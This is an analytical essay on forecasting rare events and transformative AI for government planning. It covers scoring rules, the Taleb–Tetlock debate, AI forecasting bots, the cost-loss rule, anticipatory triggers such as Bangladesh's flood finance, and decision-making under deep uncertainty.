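Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 5%. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by the square of her error, 0.04² = 0.0016. That tiny difference is easily lost in chance variation:

- If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, so the first forecaster gains 0.0024.
- If it happens, the scores are 0.9801 and 0.9025, so the first forecaster loses 0.0776.

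The standard deviation of the gap on one question is 0.08 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.008, which is five times the average gap. The standard error over n questions is this figure divided by √n, so it takes about 100 independent questions, or a century at one question a year, for the average gap to reach two standard errors.

A forecaster who dismisses a risk is even harder to catch. If the true chance is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%, the same calculation shows that detecting the error would take nearly 2,000 questions. Yet a planner who believed the 0.1% would expect only a tenth of the losses they should.

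Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, because it punishes forecasters much more for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who said 0.1% loses 0.998 when the event occurs, while one who said 1% loses only slightly less, 0.980. The logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 4.6. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a better reason to take small risks seriously, but it can't make up for missing data. Telling 1% from 5% would take about 180 questions with the logarithmic score, more than with the Brier score.

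Prediction markets also have trouble with rare events. A trader who thinks a 3-cent contract is worth 1 cent has to set aside 97 cents to bet against it, for an expected gain of 2 cents, so she may well leave the price uncorrected. Distant events are also hard to price, because at 5% interest a certain dollar in ten years is worth only 61 cents today. And a trader who bets on a large enough catastrophe can't count on collecting her winnings.

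### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb thinks better probabilities would not solve the main problem anyway. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, distinguishes bets on whether something happens from the harm it does, which can be any size. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the average loss from events above a threshold K into two parts:

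average loss = K × P(loss > K) + ∫ P(loss > x) dx, for all x above K

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that kills more than 1 million people. The first million deaths contribute 20,000 expected deaths a year. Deaths beyond the first million add 10,000 if the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls to one-eighth each time the toll doubles, and 200,000 if it falls to 47%. The correct answer to a tournament question about the 1 million threshold is 2% in both cases, but the expected deaths are 30,000 a year in one and 220,000 in the other.

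Taleb and colleagues argue that for wars and pandemics, the probabilities fall even more slowly as the death toll rises, so the formula gives no finite average. The real average is finite because deaths can't exceed the world's population, but a few extreme cases would still dominate it. Taleb and colleagues also doubt that officials would act differently if forecasters raised the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

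In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock and colleagues reply that the project was not meant to estimate extreme losses. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would be settled soon, and its question writers aimed for events with a 10% to 90% chance. They concede that their methods may help less as events get rarer. But they argue that governments can't prepare fully for every imaginable disaster, and that choosing which preparations to fund depends on judging probabilities, even if nobody writes them down. They ask what a president would have done in autumn 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

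Taleb and Tetlock even disagree about their joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). Tetlock says they recognised the two approaches as complementary, while Taleb says they meant the opposite. In the abstract, they do write that yes-or-no predictions capture real-world exposures poorly.

Taleb is right that planners need to know how large an event could be as well as how likely it is. But his own approach is hard to apply to AI, because estimating how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger takes a history of losses, and transformative AI has none. An outlook can still give a rough picture of how bad things could get by asking for the probability of crossing each of several thresholds, such as unemployment above 6%, 8% and 12%. The forecast for the highest threshold will be the hardest to check.

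### Indicators, conditional questions and question trees

Tournaments can still help with a rare or distant event if organisers ask about things that would happen before it. Scoblic and Tetlock's method of tying questions to scenarios is one way to choose these early indicators. Indicators with middling probabilities are more useful, because organisers can tell fairly quickly from forecasters' records who is good at predicting them.

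A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Organisers can score it only if the condition is met. Policymakers often want this kind of answer. Replying to a comment by the political scientist Paul Poast, Tetlock and colleagues agree that officials would learn more from how sanctions or an ultimatum would change Iran's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons than from the chance alone.

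Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as statements about cause. Forecasters might expect higher unemployment if the government expands retraining, simply because ministers would expand it only once people were losing their jobs. Comparing that forecast with the one for no expansion would make retraining look harmful.

A question tree links several conditional questions. In an invented example, forecasters give a 50% chance that AI will be able to complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027. If it can, they give a 40% chance that people will use AI for over 15% of US work by the end of 2029, and otherwise 10%. With that much use, they give a 20% chance that US unemployment will exceed 10% by 2032, and otherwise 3%. They assume that AI's ability affects unemployment only through how much people use it.

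| What forecasters know | Chance of unemployment above 10% by 2032 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7.3% |
| AI can complete the projects | 9.8% |
| AI cannot | 4.7% |
| People use AI for over 15% of work | 20% |
| People use it for less | 3% |

The question about AI use matters more, but it resolves two years later. By 2030 the organisers could score both earlier questions. The last step, from AI use to unemployment, would still be untested, and skill at forecasting software may not carry over to labour markets.

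### Why governments let them lapse

The US government has started several tournaments and markets and kept few of them. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a market on political events in the Middle East. Two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it within a day. The intelligence agencies ran an internal market from 2010 to 2020, using points instead of money. IARPA's tournament ended in 2015 as planned, since IARPA funds research and doesn't produce intelligence reports. No other agency made the tournament's methods a regular part of its analysis.

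National security professionals later told interviewers that the main obstacles were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do. Accuracy doesn't seem to have been the problem. Bureaucratic politics got in the way because a crowd forecast that contradicts a finished report embarrasses whoever signed the report, and a manager gains little by asking for one.

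In 2020, the UK government set up a tournament called Cosmic Bazaar. Civil servants, diplomats, intelligence staff and academics forecast anonymously, comment on one another's reasoning and attend seminars. One purpose, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, was to improve long-range forecasts of events that tend to get less attention than the current crisis. Anonymity should make it easier for junior officials to disagree with their department's view, but the tournament still needs senior people who want its forecasts.

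A government that wants a tournament to last should probably let the people who write the outlook choose some of the questions. For example, forecasters in a standing tournament could estimate the probability that the Strait of Hormuz will reopen in March 2027, as the IMF assumes, and the IMF could print that probability beside its growth forecast.

### AI forecasters

Forecasts used to require a crowd of patient volunteers, but AI can now produce them cheaply. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process.

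The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. The score is logarithmic, so a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question is like giving the actual outcome a 61% probability when the bots gave it 50%. A 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%.

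The summer result shows no statistically significant difference between the two teams. Metaculus (2026) warned after the spring contest that such a result doesn't mean the teams are equal. On the 99 questions both teams answered in spring, the results were consistent with anything from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine.

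Evidence from another test is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems were level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment, which grew out of the tournament project, sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair, and the Institute also lists the old human baseline as a caveat.

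Good Judgment also complains that AI systems may copy the prediction-market prices they can see. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the test did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Governments most need forecasts on questions that have no market, so this test provides little evidence of how useful AI would be on those questions.

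The trend still favours AI. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He has an interest in saying this because he works with an AI forecasting company, but bots then held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP later reported that AI systems finished first and second.

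If forecasts were cheap, a budget office could get a probability for every important assumption in its outlook and update it weekly. It could also fill in question trees with hundreds of branches, or ask the same question in ten different ways to see whether the answers agree. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already presents forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of experts and the public. It also includes the AI systems' written reasons, which officials can challenge more easily than a number alone.

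However, making more forecasts doesn't produce more wars or pandemics to score them against, so an AI system that answers a million questions about rare events will still have few outcomes to check whether its 1% forecasts should have been 5%. The bots may also share mistakes, since many run on the same few models. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, a much wider gap than for the best ten bots. Cheaper forecasts also won't help with officials who never wanted probabilities.

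An office that wants to use AI forecasters should first test them on its own questions, including some with no market price to copy. It should also keep a few human forecasters on the same questions, especially on questions about AI, because the companies that build the models have a stake in the answers.

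## Turning an outlook into decisions

An accurate probability has no effect until an official spends money or changes a plan because of it. In Somalia, specialists issued increasingly urgent warnings for 11 months before the declaration of famine in July 2011, but donors and aid agencies mobilised only afterwards, as Bailey recounts in *Managing Famine Risk*. Tens of thousands of people died, and better forecasts would probably not have saved many of them, because the forecasts were already good.

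### Why officials don't act on warnings

Bailey argues that delay is often politically rational. A donor government that sends aid early may face criticism for wasting taxpayers' money or letting supplies reach a hostile armed group, and it may hope that another donor will pay. The people at risk can't vote a foreign government out of office. Leaders of the affected country may not want to admit to a crisis. In 2005 Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, said that his people "look well fed". According to ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia*, decision-makers also struggled with the uncertainty in the forecasts, which gave no definite figure for how many people would die.

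Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, put more of the blame on the warnings. They studied warnings about foreign conflicts and found that analysts seldom labelled their reports as warnings and often hedged the message or buried it in routine reporting. Researchers looking back after a war therefore count more warnings than officials could have noticed at the time. The passages on terrorism that the CIA later collected from *Global Trends 2015* have the same problem.

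The famine warnings were explicit, so clear writing is not enough, but unclear writing is probably the easiest part of the problem to fix. In an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022), De Franco advises analysts to write for a specific recipient and explain how the event would harm that person's interests. She adds that recipients need to know and trust the analyst, and that a warning can come too early for someone already busy with current crises. HCSS (2022), a security think tank in The Hague, recommends a one-page alert and a spoken briefing for senior officials.

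In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues blame inaction on ambiguous mandates and on decision-makers who demand more certainty before they act. An analyst can reduce both problems by naming the person who has to decide, offering an option that person has the power and money to take, and stating the consequences of waiting. Telling a government that AI "could disrupt labour markets" does none of this. Suppose the analyst tells the head of a benefits agency that there is a 15% chance of AI displacing a million workers by 2030, that the agency's computers can handle only half a million new claims, and that an upgrade takes 18 months. She then knows that if she waits for claims to rise before upgrading, some people could go without benefits for 18 months.

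### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for when a risk justifies a precaution. Suppose the precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if the event happens. On average it pays to act when the probability p, multiplied by L, is greater than C, which means when

p > C ÷ L

A measure that costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 2%. A forecaster who puts the probability at 1% expects the measure to save 1 and recommends against it, while a forecaster who puts it at 5% expects it to save 5 and recommends it. If the measure cost 0.5, both would recommend it, and if it cost 10, neither would, so in either case officials would not need to decide which forecaster is right.

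In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) used this rule to compare a single best forecast of summer rain in Europe with a set of forecasts that together gave a probability. For people whose precautions cost very little or very much relative to the loss, the single forecast was no better than knowing how often it usually rains. The probabilities were useful to many more people. Emergency planners often consider cheap precautions against enormous losses, so an outlook with only a baseline gives them the wrong kind of forecast.

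The rule works well for frost or heavy rain, but several of its assumptions fail for AI:

- **The precaution prevents the whole loss.** If the measure costing 2 prevents only 40% of the loss of 100, the threshold rises from 2% to 5%. Nobody has good data on how much any AI policy would prevent.
- **The decision comes up many times.** A farmer who follows the rule every winter will come out ahead. A government may face transformative AI only once, and could reasonably pay more than the rule allows to avoid a loss it couldn't recover from.
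- **The same person pays and benefits.** A labour ministry might pay for a precaution that mainly helps the health service, or other countries.
- **The probability doesn't depend on the precaution.** Sandbags have no effect on the rain, but a law that slows AI development changes the chance of the event itself.
- **The choice is now or never.** Officials can usually wait for more evidence, at a price.

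Officials can include the effect of delay in the calculation. Suppose the event has a 5% probability and would cause a loss of 100, acting now costs 2, and officials will know for certain in a year whether the event is coming. If acting in a year would prevent only half the loss, waiting costs 0.05 × (2 + 50) = 2.6 on average, so they should act now. If it would still prevent 80% of the loss, waiting costs 0.05 × (2 + 20) = 1.1 on average, so they should wait.

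*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) builds timing into a formal model of when an analyst should raise an alert, with Pearl Harbor as its example. The model uses the leader's costs and attitude to risk, because analysts aren't supposed to apply their own preferences. An AI outlook could sensibly divide the work the same way, with forecasters supplying p and ministers supplying C and L. But the model also assumes that an alert can only be premature, never false. This suits a war that is certain to come eventually, but not explosive growth, which may never happen.

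### Triggers that release money

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that obliges an institution to revise its outlook or act. The UN used one for flood relief in Bangladesh. On 26 June 2020 its emergency relief coordinator approved a plan for that year's monsoon. Eight days later a forecast reached the agreed threshold and money went to aid agencies automatically, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. More than 23,000 very poor households received enough cash for about two weeks' food. The Center for Global Development reports that the cash arrived about three months earlier than in a similar response the year before.

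The trigger had two stages. The Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025) describes a version in which preparations start when the forecast ten days ahead shows more than a 50% chance of a flood. The agencies release the full response only after a later forecast, so a false alarm at the first stage costs relatively little. Bangladesh now has 24 such schemes for 8 kinds of hazard, with over $36 million set aside, according to UN Bangladesh's *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh* (2026). The benefits vary, and Anticipation Hub's *Beyond ‘Does it work?’* links them to the severity of the shock, the size of the payment and whether households can do anything useful with early help.

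The World Food Programme says acting early requires an agreed plan, reliable warning information and agreed finance. At best, most proposals for AI triggers have only reliable warning information.

### RAND's triggers and AI in late 2026

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare contingency plans for AGI arriving soon and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider longer timelines. Their two examples of such evidence are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

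The best models could complete test tasks of about 40 hours in November 2026, and at the recent pace they will reach two working weeks around March 2027. An annual outlook published in January could therefore be out of date by spring. But the trigger doesn't specify a success rate, and a model that finishes half of such projects is much less useful than one that finishes nine in ten. It also doesn't specify whether success on a test is enough, given that the tasks AI completes inside companies are much shorter.

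The research trigger is even harder to check, because companies don't publish an agreed measure of how much research AI does. METR estimates that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did its part of the work instantly and people moved to the rest, that speedup would mean AI did 41% of the research, with a range of 17% to 58%. The true share could be higher, since a shortage of computing power can hold back progress however much of the work AI does. So AI may already have passed the 50% mark at Anthropic, and no one could confirm it.

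Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to track this internally, using measures such as the share of code and experiments that AI produces, and to record it in a standard format that they could later share with governments. They expect companies to be reluctant to act alone, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Part of their own table of AI's abilities was out of date within months. In early 2026 they listed FrontierMath as a test on which the best models were well below expert level, but by September AI had solved nearly all of the test's hardest tier.

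Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers but advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests designed to last for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that people will dispute what they mean once AI reaches them.

They are right that nobody can write the correct AI law now and have a test score bring it into force. But no government had attached a response to the milestones they list, so these weren't triggers in the Bangladeshi sense, and we can learn little from them about what would have happened if one had. Flood agencies can also check a threshold against many past monsoons, while an AI threshold may be crossed only once. The best compromise is probably for a trigger to require a named official to publish a revised forecast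 or make a decision by a fixed date, and to release money automatically only for cheap preparations.

Deciding this beforehand also helps because people choose badly in a hurry. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants' advice to the US government after an AGI breakthrough depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a response aggressive enough to bypass normal procedures.

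The triggers below are invented, but each one specifies a measurement, someone to check it and a consequence.

| What happens | Who checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes 8 in 10 software projects of 80 hours on a private test | Government evaluators, every quarter | The budget office publishes a revised baseline within 60 days |
| AI does half of all research hours at two leading companies, by an agreed definition | Independent evaluators with access to company data | Security ministers decide on new safeguards within 30 days |
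| People use AI for more than 8% of work | The statistics office | The benefits agency begins upgrading its computers |
| Unemployment in the most exposed jobs rises 2 points more than in other jobs | The statistics office | Payments to displaced workers begin |

The table uses different evidence for different policies, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. They want security measures to depend on what AI can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for measurable effects on jobs before helping workers, but the systems that deliver this help have to be built years earlier.

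A trigger therefore has to go off early enough for the response to be ready. Suppose a response takes 18 months to prepare. At the recent pace, the length of task AI can complete grows 32-fold in that time. To be ready for AI that can complete a 2,000-hour task, about a year of work, officials would have to start preparing when AI can complete a task of about 62 hours. That is not far above AI's level in November 2026. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of the preparation they recommend will come too late.

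A stronger response, suggested in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, is to choose thresholds at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. If research passed these thresholds, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The paper expresses doubt about whether this would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly.

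### Planning without probabilities

Some critics think AI policy shouldn't rest on probabilities of catastrophe at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past events, but nothing like human extinction from AI has happened. She can calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. Or she can offer a personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a guess. Her track record doesn't help either, because forecasting scores barely measure accuracy on rare events.

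In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Under the cost-loss rule, a measure worth taking only if the risk exceeds 2% would be justified by the median expert's estimate but not by the median superforecaster's. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, because it couldn't explain the number to the people it restricts. They recommend policies that make sense across the range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

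This is a strong argument against using one extinction estimate to justify a costly law. It applies much less to most of an official outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, for which forecasters can build a track record.

Research on decisions under deep uncertainty offers a more formal way to manage without agreed probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND proposed testing policies against a very large number of possible futures and looking for one that does reasonably well in most of them. One common measure is regret, the gap between how a policy does in a given future and how the best policy for that future would have done. Suppose a labour ministry has three options, with these invented total costs:

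| Option | Cost if AI has a small effect | Cost if AI displaces many workers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Small programme that can expand quickly | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| Large programme | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The ministry can work out that the small programme has the lowest maximum regret without estimating any probability, but it still has to judge mass displacement likely enough to include in the table. The small programme has the lowest expected cost if the probability of mass displacement is between about 7% and 62%. Below 7%, the ministry would do better with no programme. So people who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 50% can agree on what to do, while someone who puts it at 1% has good reason to object.

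Building general resilience still requires a judgment about which shocks matter. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries able to absorb AI accidents will compete better. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. Some measures, such as spare hospital capacity or backups that attackers can't reach, would help in many emergencies. But no government can afford to withstand everything, and Frelinger and Mueller make a choice about which shocks matter when they propose ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Before Covid-19, UK officials relied on general capabilities that they had in practice designed around influenza.

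Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That is reasonable only because an invasion seems extremely unlikely, which is a judgment of probability. Their test that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible is also too strict, since it would rule out stockpiling equipment that is useful only in a pandemic. A reader commenting on their essay objects that if the estimates are too unreliable to support restrictions on AI, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. They reply in advance that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

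Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance separately from probability. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen. The evidence supports a star on one side in six (17%), and it leaves a star possible on four in six (67%). A single estimate of 33% would hide that gap. An outlook could likewise state how much evidence supports an AI risk and how much counts against it. If the ministry in the example found that the chance of mass displacement was at least 10% and at most 60%, it could choose the small programme without narrowing the range. (Lohn warns that his two numbers don't always work as limits on the probability, especially when experts contradict one another.)

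### False alarms

A government that follows the cost-loss rule will take many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If it spends 2 on each of 20 unrelated risks, each with a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100, it spends 40 and on average prevents one loss of 100. The spending is worthwhile, but the public will see 19 wasted programmes. Bailey recommends that institutions protect officials who take reasonable risks, and record the reasons for every decision, including decisions not to act. An official who had recorded in advance that the risk was 5% and the threshold for acting was 2% would find it easier to defend her decision.

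Guarding against the worst outcomes means accepting even more false alarms. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. To minimise the average loss, the forecaster should accept false alarms on about 8% of quiet days, but to limit unusually bad months, the forecaster should accept them on 23%. By the paper's formulas, the higher rate catches about 75% of the events instead of 47%, but it raises average monthly costs by about a fifth, almost to what they would be without any precautions.

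The harm from a false alarm about AI is also harder to see than the harm from an unnecessary evacuation. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody starts. Ignoring a real danger is harmful too, in part because it can lead to bad policy. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* warns that a public backlash against AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Officials can limit both kinds of harm by starting with measures they can reverse, like the first stage of the Bangladeshi trigger.

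### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip became a target for the industry, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts can work the same way, because predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent. An official outlook that gives early AGI a high probability might encourage governments to race for it, and one that gives an AI bust a high probability might frighten investors into selling.

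Forecasts can also lead people to prevent what was predicted. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expects governments to deflect it, the chance of disaster is low, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to. The problem is harder for AI because companies try to make their models controllable as part of ordinary product development, so there is no obvious case without precautions to compare with.

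Conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each policy, avoid some of this confusion. For example, forecasters might estimate a 7% chance that unemployment will exceed 10% by 2032 under current law, and a 4% chance if the government expands wage insurance. Ministers could then use the policy's expected effect, a reduction of 3 percentage points, in the cost-loss rule. If they expanded wage insurance and unemployment stayed low, critics couldn't fairly call the 7% forecast a false alarm, because it assumed the law wouldn't change.
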